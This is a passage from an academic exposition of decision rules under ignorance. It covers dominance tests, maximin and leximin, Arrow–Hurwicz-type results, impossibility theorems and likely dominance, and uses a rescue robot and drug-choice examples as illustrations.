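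Every state outside the set gets a probability of zero. The outcomes are numbered from the worst up, and the step in utility from outcome k − 1 to outcome k is set to 1/(n + 1)^k, so all the steps above outcome k add up to less than 1/n of the step from k − 1 to k. Each state in the set gets a weight of (n + 1)^k, where k is the number assigned to *a*'s outcome in that state. Dividing each weight by the total of the weights gives the probabilities.

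If a rival *b* is never worse than *a* on the set, the two tie there, because *b* would dominate *a* if it were also better in some state. If *b* is worse in some state, its weighted loss there is at least (n + 1)^k × 1/(n + 1)^k = 1. Its weighted gain is less than 1/n in each of the other states, and there are at most n − 1 of them. The gains therefore add up to less than 1, so *a* has the higher expected utility.

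For Jill's drug A and both states, this method makes the states equally likely and makes the step from death to relief three times as large as the step from relief to a cure. If death has a utility of 0, relief has a utility of 3 and a cure has a utility of 4. Drug A then has an expected utility of 3, and drugs B and C each have an expected utility of 2.

If the set contains every state, the method gives every state a positive probability. So if the agent must give every state some chance, however small, an action can be best exactly when nothing weakly dominates it. Cheng and Börgers (2023) note in *Dominance and Optimality* that game theorists have interpreted such beliefs as a sign of caution. The requirement seems reasonable for an agent that has listed each state as possible, and it would eliminate the weaker drug.

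The test also works without probabilities. Suppose an agent has only a set of states it considers possible, and avoids any action that another weakly dominates on that set. An observer who knows the agent's ranking but not which states it considers possible can rule out exactly the actions that fail Börgers's test. *Optimism and Pessimism in Strategic Interactions under Ignorance* (Guarino and Ziegler, 2021) applies this reading to games, where players can repeat the elimination once they expect the others to avoid such actions too.

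### Random mixtures and attitudes to risk

Börgers's theorem lets the utilities vary along with the probabilities. If the utilities are fixed, the agent may be able to reject more actions, depending on its attitude to risk.

Suppose Jill could toss a coin to decide between drugs B and C. In either state, John would then have a 50% chance of a cure and a 50% chance of death. Let death have a utility of 0, a cure 1, and relief some number m in between. If m is below 1/2, the coin toss is better than drug A in both states. Drug A then cannot be best for any probabilities, because if the chance that B is the cure is p, the expected utilities of B and C are p and 1 − p, and one of these is always at least 1/2. Jill would know that A was the wrong choice, but not whether to choose B or C instead. If m is 1/2 or more, A is best when the two states are equally likely.

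Cheng and Börgers prove a general version of this result. With finitely many actions and states and fixed utilities, an action maximises expected utility for some probabilities exactly when no other action or random mixture of other actions is better in every state. They stress that the result depends on including mixtures. For example, drug A can be wrong for every probability even though neither B nor C is better in both states.

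One agent is more risk-averse than another if, whenever the other prefers a certain outcome to a gamble, it does too. For Jill's three outcomes, this means that the gain in utility from relief to a cure is smaller relative to the gain from death to relief. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *The comparative statics of dominance*, point out that this comparison makes sense even when the outcomes aren't sums of money. They prove that if no mixture of actions dominates an action, this remains true when the agent becomes more risk-averse. No other change to the utilities guarantees this in every finite problem, except changes that erase differences between outcomes. Weinstein (2016), in *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior*, had similarly found that risk aversion enlarges the set of choices that players can justify in games.

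Bulat Gafarov and Bruno Salcedo showed in *Ordinal dominance and risk aversion* (2015) that, for a sufficiently risk-averse agent, allowing mixtures eliminates no actions beyond those that already fail Börgers's test. A ranking sets no limit on how risk-averse an agent may be, so being able to toss a coin gives an agent that knows only the ranking no further grounds for rejecting an action. But an agent that loves risk enough can justify only actions that are best in at least one state, which would exclude Jill's drug A.

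### The robot's three actions

In the nine-outcome table, no two actions tie in any state. Guarino and Ziegler note that without ties, Börgers's test reduces to strict dominance by a single action. An action that fails the test must be weakly dominated by another action on the full set of states, and if there are no ties, that other action is better in every state. None of the robot's three actions is better than another in all three states, so all three pass.

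If the robot were certain of s1, the east wall (B) would be best, and if it were certain of s2 or s3, the west wall (C) would be. Waiting (A) isn't best in any state, and the robot can have a reason to wait only if it considers both s1 and s2 possible. If it could rule out s1, the west wall would be better than waiting in both remaining states, and if it could rule out s2, the east wall would be.

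That robot also has to be fairly risk-averse. Suppose the ranks from 1 to 9 really were the utilities. A coin toss between the two walls would then have expected utilities of 5, 4.5 and 7 in the three states, compared with 3, 4 and 5 for waiting. No probabilities at all could then make waiting the best choice. In general, some mixture of the two walls beats waiting in every state exactly when

[u(3) − u(1)] / [u(9) − u(1)] + [u(4) − u(2)] / [u(7) − u(2)] < 1.

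In s1 and s2, waiting leads to an outcome between those of the two walls, and each fraction measures how far up it lies. To beat waiting, a mixture of the two walls needs a chance of the east wall greater than the first fraction in s1, and a chance of the west wall greater than the second in s2. The two chances add up to 1, so a mixture can beat waiting in both states only if the fractions add up to less than 1. They add up to 0.65 with the ranks and to about 1.39 with the low-gap numbers, which put a wide gap between outcomes 2 and 3. Waiting was best under the low-gap numbers when the states were equally likely.

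Börgers's test avoids several problems that affected the scoring rules. Its verdict stays the same when designers split a state in two without changing the outcomes, add worn blades that nobody would use, or recode the outcomes while preserving their order. Curello and colleagues show that dominance by single actions holds even when the outcomes in each state are recoded separately, because it compares actions only within a state. For the same reason, the test does not use the robot's knowledge that waiting in s3 leads to a worse outcome than the east wall does in s1.

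### Allowing every action that passes

On a *permissive* reading of the test, every action that passes is morally allowed. An action that fails would be wrong on any acceptable probabilities and utilities, so an agent has no defence for choosing it. If the agent chooses an action that passes, it can point to some probabilities and utilities that make the choice correct, and a critic who knows only the ranking cannot show that those numbers are mistaken. Excluding more actions might rule out the best one.

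The philosopher Isaac Levi developed a related idea in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974) and *Hard Choices* (1986). Levi's agent may be unable to settle on one probability function or one utility function, and keeps a set of functions that it has found no reason to exclude. An option is *E-admissible* if it maximises expected utility for at least one permissible combination of the two. If the agent has excluded nothing except utilities that violate the ranking, the E-admissible actions are exactly those that pass Börgers's test. (Guarino and Ziegler use "admissible" differently, for an action that no other action weakly dominates.)

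Levi did not regard E-admissible options as equally good, because the conflict between the permissible functions remains unresolved. Since the agent may still need to act, he allowed a second step, in which the agent compares the E-admissible options by their worst outcomes. The robot's three actions are all E-admissible, and this step selects waiting. The second step considers only options that pass the first, so if the ranks were the utilities, waiting would be excluded and the robot would cut through the east wall instead.

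### The complaint about recklessness

The permissive reading allows some choices that look reckless. Kolodny and MacFarlane's driver would be justified in speeding through the blind intersection if the driver were certain that no car was coming, so speeding passes the test. The reading also allows the robot to cut through the west wall, even though this could kill everyone inside.

A defender can reply that we call the driver reckless because we know more than the ranking, which would be the same if the only hazard were a mud puddle. The objection is then that the agent has too little information, and the remedy is to give it more.

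Ruling out speeding requires more information about both values and probabilities. Suppose the driver knows that the loss from crashing instead of slowing is 999 times the loss from slowing instead of speeding safely. Speeding then has the higher expected utility only if the chance of a clear road is above 99.9%. The driver could still think a clear road is that likely, so speeding can have the higher expected utility unless the driver must also assign at least a 0.1% chance to a car being there.

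This reply explains why the test cannot rule out reckless actions, but it does not show that they are permissible. Passing the test means only that the ranking provides no decisive objection. People usually know, at least roughly, that a crash is much worse than a delay, and a driver who ignores this can't defend speeding by saying the ranking omitted it. Designers who know that some outcomes would be catastrophic have the same reason not to treat every action that passes as permissible.

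### Choices that are harmless one at a time

A further problem arises when an agent makes several choices in a row. Suppose the robot has propped up the entrance with steel props, which in every state leads to an outcome ranked just above the one the table gives for waiting. It leaves for the west wall, but changes its mind before cutting anything and returns to the entrance. The steel props are now under rubble, so it has to use timber, which leads to the outcomes in the table. Each switch was allowed, since neither the entrance nor the west wall dominates the other. Yet the robot has learned nothing new, and in every state the outcome is worse than if it had stayed at the entrance.

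Gustafsson objected that the Borda rule sometimes *requires* a series of choices that is unacceptable under every theory. The permissive reading only allows such a series, so the robot could avoid the loss without breaking any rule, but it isn't required to.

One reply is to apply the test to whole plans. Keeping the steel props strictly dominates the plan of leaving them and coming back to use timber. Guarino's theorem implies that an agent can justify a plan by a single utility function and a consistent system of beliefs exactly when the plan passes Börgers's test at every decision point it could reach. This helps if the robot foresees both choices, but if the second comes as a surprise, the robot had no complete plan to reject.

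The robot could instead choose one permissible set of probabilities and utilities and keep to it until it learns something new. It could then switch from the steel props to the west wall, or from the west wall back to the timber, only if the new option had at least as high an expected utility as the old one. Without learning anything new, it could not make both switches, because timber is worse than steel in every state. This works even when the robot foresees nothing, but it commits the robot to numbers it chose arbitrarily.

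It also makes what the robot may do depend on its past. Two robots could stand at the west wall with the same information and the same options, and only the one that had never had steel props would be allowed to choose timber. The philosopher Adam Elga objected to this kind of dependence in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), arguing that earlier offers which no longer affect the outcomes should not change what it is rational to choose. The objection has some merit if the only question is whether the last choice was rational. Designers of a rescue robot still have a practical reason to accept the dependence, since the people under the rubble are harmed when the robot switches plans twice.

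## Judging an action by its worst or best outcome

Börgers's test rejects none of the rescue robot's three actions, so the robot needs a further rule to choose among them. Levi's second step can also serve as a rule on its own, called *maximin*, under which the agent takes the action whose worst outcome is best. Its optimistic counterpart is *maximax*, under which the agent takes the action with the best possible outcome.

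| Action | Worst outcome | Middle outcome | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A**: wait | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **B**: east wall | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| **C**: west wall | 1 | 7 | 8 |

Maximin selects waiting (A), and maximax selects the east wall (B), the only action that could get everyone out unharmed.

Both rules need only the ranking, but they use comparisons between outcomes in different states, which Börgers's test does not. A's worst outcome occurs in s1 and B's in s2, and the designers can compare them because all nine outcomes are on one list. If they could rank outcomes only within each state, they could just as well move all of s2's outcomes up the list until B's outcome there was better than A's in s1. Maximin would then select B.

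AI researchers are interested in maximin partly because it is compact. In *On the Foundations of Qualitative Decision Theory*, Brafman and Tennenholtz describe an agent whose information is the set of states it cannot rule out. Twenty states give over a million such sets, too many for a designer to list an action for each. A maximin agent with two actions needs only forty ranked entries, one for each action in each state. They prove that such a table can reproduce any policy for choosing between two actions that is *closed under unions*, meaning that if the agent would take the same action on either of two sets of states, it would also take it on the two sets combined.

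One of their examples makes closure under unions look reasonable. An agent told to bring coffee when the weather is cold or warm, and also when it is warm or hot, should bring coffee when the weather could be any of the three. Their other example makes it harder to accept. Alex likes Swiss chocolate and dislikes all other kinds. He would eat an unmarked bar that he knew to be Swiss or American, and also one that he knew to be Swiss or French. Closure under unions then requires him to eat a bar that could be any of the three. But Alex might well think that a one-in-two chance of Swiss chocolate is worth taking and a one-in-three chance isn't, which is a distinction a maximin agent cannot make.

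### Breaking ties

Maximin often produces ties. For the patient whose second infection no drug can treat, the drug that cures the first infection has outcomes (3, 1), and the drug that only relieves it has outcomes (2, 1). Both drugs have a worst outcome of 1, so maximin treats them as equally good, even though the drug that cures weakly dominates the one that relieves. Maximin also treats doing nothing, with outcomes (1, 1), as equally good.

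*Leximin* breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on. Here the second-worst outcomes are 3 and 2, so leximin selects the cure. *Leximax* does the same starting from the best outcomes.

Another method is to set aside the states in which two actions have the same outcome and compare their worst outcomes in the remaining ones. The two drugs differ only if the patient has the first infection, and in that case a cure is better than relief. This cautious rule is called the *Cohen–Jaffray rule* or, among economists, the *protective criterion*. In *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance*, Jaffray and Cohen (1980) studied which rules an agent could follow if changes to the list of states should not affect its choices. They found that such rules cannot come from assigning personal probabilities to the states. In *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making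 under complete ignorance*, Congar and Maniquet (2010) call the rule's optimistic opposite the "hazardous" criterion. They prove that only these two criteria and a neutral combination of them satisfy their axioms, which include a strong form of dominance and indifference to duplicated states.

In the robot's table, no two actions have the same outcome in any state, and no two have the same worst outcome. Leximin and the Cohen–Jaffray rule therefore select the same action as maximin, which is to wait.

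### Why the middle outcomes drop out

Like the Hurwicz rule, maximin and maximax never rank the west wall (C) above the east wall (B), and neither does any rule in a much larger family. *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (Arrow and Hurwicz, 1977) describes an agent for whom no state is special and who has no fixed list of states. Its theorem has four conditions.

- The rule ranks all the actions completely and transitively, and its ranking of any two does not depend on which others are available.
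- An action that is at least as good as another in every state ranks at least as high.
- It makes no difference which state has which label.
- It makes no difference if someone splits a state into two with the same outcomes.

Any rule that meets these conditions ranks actions by their worst and best outcomes alone. If one action's worst and best outcomes are at least as good as another's worst and best, respectively, the first action ranks at least as high. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, points out that the theorem still holds when the agent has only a ranking of outcomes. He thinks the condition about splitting states best captures complete ignorance.

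The blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a short proof that also works for the robot's action C, with outcomes (1, 7, 8). The proof starts with two states and the actions (1, 8) and (8, 1), which rank equally because they differ only in the labels of the states. Splitting the second state in two turns them into (1, 8, 8) and (8, 1, 1), which must still rank equally. Relabelling the states turns (8, 1, 1) into (1, 1, 8), so (1, 8, 8) and (1, 1, 8) also rank equally. C is at least as good as (1, 1, 8) in every state and no better than (1, 8, 8) in any, so it ranks equally with both. The same argument works for any other outcome between 1 and 8 in place of the 7.

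Cutting through the west wall, which would kill everyone inside in one of the three states, therefore ranks no higher than an action that would kill them all in two. This is hard to accept, and a commenter on the post suggested treating the theorem as an impossibility result. On this view, an agent who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to weigh the middle outcomes, and so has no adequate rule.

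Ben Larbi and colleagues reach the same family of rules without using states, for an agent that knows only the set of outcomes each action might have. Under one of their axioms, if some options are removed but at least one of the best actions remains, the best actions on the shorter list are exactly the original best ones that are left. The other axiom applies when every possible outcome of one action is at least as good as every possible outcome of another. If both actions then gain the same extra possible outcome, the first must still rank at least as high as the second.

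The second axiom lets us drop the middle outcomes. Since {1, 7} is at least as good as {1}, adding 8 to both makes {1, 7, 8} at least as good as {1, 8}. Since {8} is at least as good as {7, 8}, adding 1 to both makes {1, 8} at least as good as {1, 7, 8}. The two sets therefore rank equally.

This family includes maximin, maximax, versions of each that break ties using the other extreme, and, if the values are cardinal, the Hurwicz rule. It excludes leximin, which violates the axiom. Adding outcome 3 to the sets {1, 2, 4} and {1} gives {1, 2, 3, 4} and {1, 3}. The axiom requires the first to rank at least as high as the second, but leximin ranks the second higher because its second-worst outcome is 3 instead of 2.

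The theorems therefore allow some rules that rank A above B and others that rank B above A. No rule they allow can rank C above B, because B's worst and best outcomes are both better than C's.

### Turning one cautious choice into a policy

Maskin narrows the choice with two more conditions. *Ordinality* requires the rule to give the same verdict in any two decisions whose outcomes form the same pattern of better and worse. *Weak pessimism* requires the rule, in at least one decision, to select an action over another whose best outcome is better.

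A single cautious choice of this kind commits the agent to maximin. The rejected action had the better best outcome, so its worst outcome must have been worse, or it would have ranked at least as high. The selected action's range, from worst outcome to best, therefore lay inside the rejected action's range. By ordinality, whenever one range lies inside another in this way, the action with the inner range must rank higher. If neither range lies inside the other and they share no endpoint, one action has both the better worst outcome and the better best outcome, so it ranks higher anyway. In both cases, the action with the better worst outcome ranks higher. For ranges that share an endpoint, Maskin uses a continuity condition and the requirement that an action rank higher if it is better in every state.

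The range from 3 to 5 lies inside both 2 to 9 and 1 to 8. A robot that satisfied these conditions and had ever made a cautious choice about anything would have to wait at the entrance.

But ordinality requires more than using a ranking. Consider a rule, made up here for comparison, that first avoids any action that could kill everyone inside, where possible, and then takes the action with the best possible outcome. This rule eliminates C and selects B over A. It belongs to Arrow and Hurwicz's family, and recoding does not affect it because its threshold is a particular outcome, not a number. Ordinality excludes it because the rule would give a different verdict if the worst outcome were a sprained ankle, even if the ranking were the same. Anyone who thinks some harms are different in kind from others therefore has reason to reject ordinality. They would need to know where the threshold is,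 which the ranking doesn't specify, but that is much less information than a value for every outcome.

Maskin also derives leximin. He requires a weakly dominating action to rank higher, and allows the agent to ignore states in which all the actions have equally good outcomes. Together with ordinality and the conditions on ranking and labels, these two conditions leave only leximin and leximax if there are infinitely many levels of outcome, and weak pessimism then rules out leximax. With few levels, other rules can also satisfy all these conditions. If there are only three, a rule could follow leximin in almost every case but rank (1, 3, 3) above (2, 2, 2). To exclude such rules, Maskin adds a weakened version of the condition about splitting states, which applies only when no two actions have any outcome in common. He could not use the full version because leximin violates it.

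### Splitting a state in two

Suppose the doctor can choose between a drug that does nothing for the first infection and cures the second, (1, 3), and a drug that relieves the first and does nothing for the second, (2, 1). The worst outcome of each is 1, so leximin compares the second-worst outcomes, 3 and 2, and selects the first drug.

The doctor then reads in a textbook that the first infection comes in two strains, and that each drug affects both strains in the same way. If the doctor lists the strains as separate states, the outcomes become (1, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 1). The second-worst outcomes are now 1 and 2, so leximin selects the second drug, even though nothing that matters to the patient has changed.

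Leximin has this problem because its verdict depends on how many states lead to a bad outcome. Under maximin that number makes no difference, so the drugs tie however finely the doctor divides the infections. But maximin also gives a tie in the earlier case, where one drug cures, the other only relieves, and the cure has no disadvantage.

*Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson 2022) shows that a transitive ranking of actions can't ignore how states are labelled, ignore how they are split, and always place an action above one it weakly dominates. Take the actions (2, 1) and (1, 2), which rank equally because they differ only in the labels of the states. If splitting the second state makes no difference, (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2) also rank equally. So do (1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 1), which differ only in labels. By transitivity, (2, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1) must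 then rank equally, although (2, 2, 1) weakly dominates (2, 1, 1). The proof also assumes that the ranking of two actions doesn't depend on which others are available. Each cautious rule violates a different one of these conditions.

| Rule | Splitting a state makes no difference | A weakly dominating action ranks higher | Ties are transitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leximin | No | Yes | Yes |
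| Cohen–Jaffray | Yes | Yes | No |

The Cohen–Jaffray rule is consistent with every step except the last. It ties (2, 1, 1) with (1, 2, 2), and (1, 2, 2) with (2, 2, 1), but ranks (2, 2, 1) above (2, 1, 1). Jaffray and Cohen proved that all the rules they studied have intransitive ties of this kind.

These ties look more like missing verdicts than verdicts of equality, because improving (2, 1, 1) to (2, 2, 1) still leaves it tied with (1, 2, 2). A defender could say that the rule gives no verdict on these pairs. Gustafsson would resist this for (1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 1), because whatever advantage (2, 2, 1) has in the first state, (1, 2, 2) has exactly the same advantage in the third.

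Gustafsson prefers to let the verdict depend on how the states are divided, and looks for a division that isn't arbitrary. He suggests counting two states as distinct whenever some possible option, available or not, would have different outcomes in them. He concedes that this would probably produce a very large number of states. Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, objects that an agent who treats these states as equally likely will make absurd bets. For example, someone who has seen a thousand ravens, all black, would bet that the next one isn't, because there are more ways for a raven not to be black.

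### Ranking every set of outcomes

An agent without a list of states has to compare sets of outcomes, and may want a policy that covers every set it could face. Kannai and Peleg (1984) proved that two modest conditions on such a policy are incompatible. The first, the *Gärdenfors principle*, is that adding an outcome better than everything in a set makes the set better, and adding one worse than everything in it makes the set worse. The second, *monotonicity*, is that if one set is better than another, adding the same new outcome to both does not reverse the preference.

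Geist and Endriss (2014) explain in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* that these conditions are plausible when the agent will get exactly one outcome from the set and cannot influence which one. If the agent could pick the outcome, adding a bad one to the set would do no harm.

Kannai and Peleg prove that if there are six or more outcomes and no two are equally good, no complete and transitive ranking of all the non-empty sets of outcomes meets both conditions. They first show that under these conditions, every set ranks equally with the set of just its worst and best outcomes. They then number six of the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best) and compare {4} with {2, 5}.

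If {4} were better than {2, 5}, adding outcome 1 to both sets would make {1, 4} at least as good as {1, 2, 5}. But these sets have the same worst outcome and the second has a better best outcome, so the Gärdenfors principle makes the second one better. Therefore {4} is not better than {2, 5}. Since {3} is worse than {4}, {2, 5} is better than {3}. Adding outcome 6 to both of these sets makes {2, 5, 6} at least as good as {3, 6}. But their best outcomes are the same and {2, 5, 6} has the worse worst outcome, so it must be worse, which is a contradiction.

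Maximin avoids the contradiction by violating the Gärdenfors principle, since it does not rank {3, 6} above {3}. Breaking maximin's ties by the best outcome gives a rule that satisfies the principle but violates monotonicity. This rule ranks {4} above {2, 5}, but when outcome 1 is added to both sets, it ranks {1, 2, 5} above {1, 4}.

An agent can also keep both conditions by leaving some sets unranked. Kannai and Peleg describe a ranking that places one set at least as high as another only if its worst and best outcomes are both at least as good. For the robot, this ranks B above C but does not compare A with either. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (2021) shows that leaving out a single set can be enough to make the two conditions compatible. But a stronger form of monotonicity, which requires a strict preference to remain strict, conflicts with the Gärdenfors principle even for incomplete rankings.

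Conflicts like this are common. Geist and Endriss used a computer to search about a million combinations of 20 principles from the literature, for up to eight outcomes, and found 84 minimal sets of principles that cannot all hold at once. Other researchers had claimed in print that one of these sets was consistent.

Despite the theorem, the robot can still choose, because it has only three sets of outcomes to compare. Kannai and Peleg stress that many specific problems have satisfactory solutions. But the theorem does rule out a general policy that covers every possible decision and satisfies both conditions.

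### How far to guard against disaster

Maximin at least provides a guarantee. If the robot waits, its designers can say that the outcome will be no worse than 3, whichever state is actual, and neither wall allows them to promise as much. This has some moral weight, because the people under the rubble would suffer the consequences of a failed gamble and nobody can ask whether they want to take it. (The philosopher John Rawls, who defended a maximin criterion for sharing goods among people, insisted in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974) that it is very different from the rule for uncertain choices.)

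*Collective decision under ignorance* (2021) treats maximin as an expression of the precautionary principle and finds it difficult for a group to apply. In its model, people know only that the true probabilities lie in some set. If the group uses maximin and respects every unanimous preference, its ranking has to follow a single member's, whatever the others want. To avoid this, the group must either be less cautious or sometimes overrule a unanimous preference.

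A guarantee can also be worth very little. In the variant of the flooded mine, maximin and minimax regret both select the option that saves only one miner out of ten. Schwarz gives a more extreme example. Two people find a discarded plastic bag in a park. One offers the other a million pounds, unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron with "R.H.S." written on it in green ink, in which case the other must pay a penny. Under maximin, the person offered the bet should refuse. Schwarz thinks that every rule for choosing without probabilities is terrible, and that this helps explain why any minimally rational agent can assign probabilities.

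A defender of maximin can reply, as in the case of the speeding driver, that we know more than the ranking, since we also know that the tetrahedron is very improbable and that a penny is trivial compared with a million pounds. The reply is fair for an agent that has only a ranking and a list of states, but someone has to decide which states to list.

Suppose the robot's designers add a fourth state, in which a freak aftershock brings down the propped entrance. Waiting (A) then kills everyone inside, while cutting through either wall leads to outcome 6. A's worst outcome falls from 3 to 1, while the worst outcome of cutting through the east wall (B) is still 2. Maximin therefore switches from A to B, and so do leximin and the Cohen–Jaffray rule. If the aftershock would instead kill everyone whatever the robot did, all three actions would have the same worst outcome. Maximin would then tie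 them, but leximin and the Cohen–Jaffray rule would still select A. The designers can always think of another remote disaster, so they have to decide which ones are too unlikely to list, and that requires some idea of how likely the states are.

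## Choosing the action more likely to turn out better

Maximin gives every state on the list full weight, however unlikely it is. Agents without probabilities can often still say which of two things is more likely. A rescue team may be sure that survivors are more likely to be on the ground floor than in the basement, even if nobody can say by how much. Such a team has two rankings, one of outcomes from worse to better and one of *events* (sets of states) from less to more likely.

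Dubois, Fargier and Prade (2013), in *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty*, a paper that dates from 1997, combine the two rankings in what they call the first way that comes to mind. To compare actions f and g, the agent considers the event that f turns out at least as well as g, and the event that g turns out at least as well as f. It prefers the action whose event is more likely. If the likelihoods are probabilities, states in which the actions tie add the same amount to both sides. The agent then prefers f exactly when f is more likely to turn out better than g than to turn out worse. This rule is *likely dominance*. (It also has other names. Camacho and Pino Pérez (2021), in *Decision-making through Dominance Plausible Rule*, characterise versions of it for several kinds of likelihood ranking.)

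Suppose the robot's designers judge its three states equally likely.

| Comparison | Better in s1 | Better in s2 | Better in s3 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (west wall) and A (wait) | A | C | C | C |
| C (west wall) and B (east wall) | B | C | C | C |
| B (east wall) and A (wait) | B | A | B | B |

The robot cuts through the west wall, which no rule based on worst and best outcomes could rank above the east wall. Recoding the outcomes cannot change this choice. Adding the worn blades reversed the Borda rule's verdict, but it doesn't change the choice here because each comparison involves only two actions.

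With other probabilities, the robot chooses the west wall if the probability of s1 is below 1/2 and the east wall if it is above 1/2. It never waits, because it would prefer waiting to both walls only if s1 and s2 each had a probability above 1/2, which is impossible. So the robot would cut through the west wall even if this had a 49% chance of killing everyone inside.

The rule's verdict in Jill's case is just as bad. If she thinks drug B is even slightly more likely than drug C to be the cure, she has to prescribe B. She would then take an almost even chance of killing John to cure a skin complaint that drug A would relieve. Maximin also uses only the ranking but selects drug A, so the lack of cardinal values doesn't fully explain the bad verdict.

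### Preferences that run in a circle

Likely dominance may also fail to select any action. *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* (Fargier and Perny 2013, first published in 1999) gives an example with three equally likely states and three outcomes, which fits a doctor whose patient has one of three infections.

| Drug | First infection | Second infection | Third infection |
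|---|---|---|---|
| P | Cure | Relief | No effect |
| Q | Relief | No effect | Cure |
| R | No effect | Cure | Relief |

P is better than Q for the first and second infections, so the doctor prefers P to Q. Q is better than R for the first and third, so she prefers Q to R. But R is better than P for the second and third, so she prefers R to P. Whichever drug she picks, another has a two-in-three chance of turning out better.

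More precise values would not help her. Each drug has a one-in-three chance of a cure, of relief and of no effect, so all three have the same expected utility whatever numbers the outcomes get. Maximin and leximin also rank them equally. The cycle arises because the doctor compares the drugs only infection by infection, and so misses that they offer the same prospects overall. Cycles can also arise with margins smaller than two to one, as in a six-state example from Dubois and colleagues where each action in the cycle beats the next by 5/9 to 4/9.

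Cyclic preferences can do harm. The doctor could switch from P to R, from R to Q, and from Q back to P, preferring each new option to the one before. If each switch delayed treatment slightly, the patient would get the original drug, but later.

People do choose like this under some conditions. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed pairs of lotteries around a known paradox in probability, in which the first gamble is likely to beat the second, the second the third, and the third the first. They found that cycles could be the most common pattern in people's choices, even after considering explanations that assume transitive preferences and random error. Blavatskyy (2006), in *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner*, gives axioms for someone who prefers the lottery more likely to deliver the better outcome. So likely dominance may have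 some value as a description of human choice, but that doesn't show that doctors should follow it.

The same cycle occurs in voting. Likely dominance is majority rule if each state is treated as a voter whose vote is weighted by its probability. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that majorities can prefer one candidate to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The Borda rule avoids such cycles by giving each option a total score.

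### Why one axiom leaves only one rule

Fargier and Perny proved that there is no better way to combine the two rankings if the agent accepts an axiom they call qualitative independence, which later papers call *ordinal invariance*. Under this axiom, the preference between two actions may depend only on which has the better outcome in each state, or whether they tie there.

For example, waiting is better than the west wall in s1 and worse in s2 and s3. An action with outcomes (9, 1, 2) compares the same way with one with outcomes (3, 7, 8). Under the axiom, an agent that prefers waiting to the west wall must therefore prefer (9, 1, 2) to (3, 7, 8). Maximin violates the axiom because it chooses waiting in the first comparison and (3, 7, 8) in the second.

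The theorem also assumes that the agent can compare any two outcomes it would get for certain, and that it ranks outcomes the same way in every state it doesn't dismiss. Under these assumptions, an agent satisfies ordinal invariance exactly when it follows likely dominance for some ranking of events.

To see why, we can replace the west wall with a bet that yields the best outcome in s2 and s3 and the worst in s1, and waiting with a bet that yields the best outcome in s1 and the worst in s2 and s3. The bets rank the same way as the actions in each state, so the agent prefers the west wall to waiting exactly when it would rather bet on "s2 or s3" than on s1. Under Savage's definition, an agent thinks one event more likely than another when it would rather bet on the first. The agent therefore prefers the west wall exactly when it considers "s2 or s3" more likely than s1, which is the verdict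 of likely dominance. The same argument works for any two actions if both bets yield the best outcome in the states where the actions tie.

### What it takes to avoid cycles

An agent could accept ordinal invariance and still require its strict preferences to be transitive. Savage required indifference to be transitive too, but requiring it only of strict preferences is enough to rule out the doctor's cycle. This requirement also restricts what the agent can believe.

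In the three-drug example, the doctor prefers P to Q if the infection is more likely to be the first or second than the third. She prefers Q to R if it is more likely to be the first or third than the second. If both are true, transitivity requires her to prefer P to R. Since P is better than R only for the first infection, she must think that infection more likely than the other two combined. We can rotate the drugs to get the same result for the other infections. So if all three infections have some probability, one of them must be more probable than the other two together. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which Fargier and Perny use as a contrast, satisfy this condition, and the doctor then prefers P to Q and Q to R without a cycle.

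With more states, the same reasoning applies to any three of them, or to any three groups of them, since the actions could tie in all the other states. Each state must be more probable than all the less probable states combined, except that the two least probable states may be equally probable. Probability assignments like this become rarer as the number of states grows. An assignment drawn uniformly at random would qualify 75% of the time with three states, 12% with five, and about once in ten million times with ten.

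*Comparative possibility*, a different kind of likelihood ranking, does satisfy the requirement. The philosopher David Lewis used it in his 1973 work on counterfactuals. It treats an event as exactly as plausible as its most plausible state, so likelihoods do not add up. If rain is more plausible than an earthquake, "rain or an earthquake" is no more plausible than "rain". When the three infections are equally plausible, "second or third" is only as plausible as "first", so the doctor has no preference among the drugs.

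Dubois and colleagues prove that likely dominance always gives transitive strict preferences when the agent ranks events in this way. Suppose the agent prefers f to g and g to h. Some levels of plausibility contain a state in which the outcomes of f, g and h are not all equally good. At the highest such level, f is never worse than g and g is never worse than h, because otherwise the agent would lack one of those two preferences. In at least one state at that level, f is better than g or g is better than h. So f is better than h in at least one state at that level and worse in none, and the agent prefers f to h. Ties can still be intransitive.

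Dubois, Fargier and Perny (2003), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with preference relations and comparative uncertainty*, found that two further conditions, unanimity and anonymity, leave no alternative to a ranking of this kind. (They state the result for *necessity*, the counterpart of possibility, which makes an event more certain the less plausible its opposite is.)

### Which states decide

Fargier and Perny also worked out how any such agent behaves, whatever its ranking of events, assuming at least three levels of outcome, ordinal invariance and transitive strict preferences. Exactly one group of states then decides. If f is better than g in every state in the group, the agent prefers f, no matter what happens in the other states. If f is better in one state in the group and g is better in another, the agent has no strict preference between f and g.

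Voting theorists call such a group an *oligarchy*, and the problem here closely resembles voting. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method for combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates can meet all four of these conditions: it always produces a complete and transitive ranking, follows unanimous preferences, ranks any two candidates only by how the voters rank those two, and does not make one voter a dictator. Here the states take the place of voters, and ordinal invariance replaces the condition about two candidates. Arrow considered every possible set of voters' rankings, whereas the agent has only one ranking of outcomes. But a conceivable action can have any outcome in any state, so every pattern of agreement and disagreement between states occurs among the conceivable actions.

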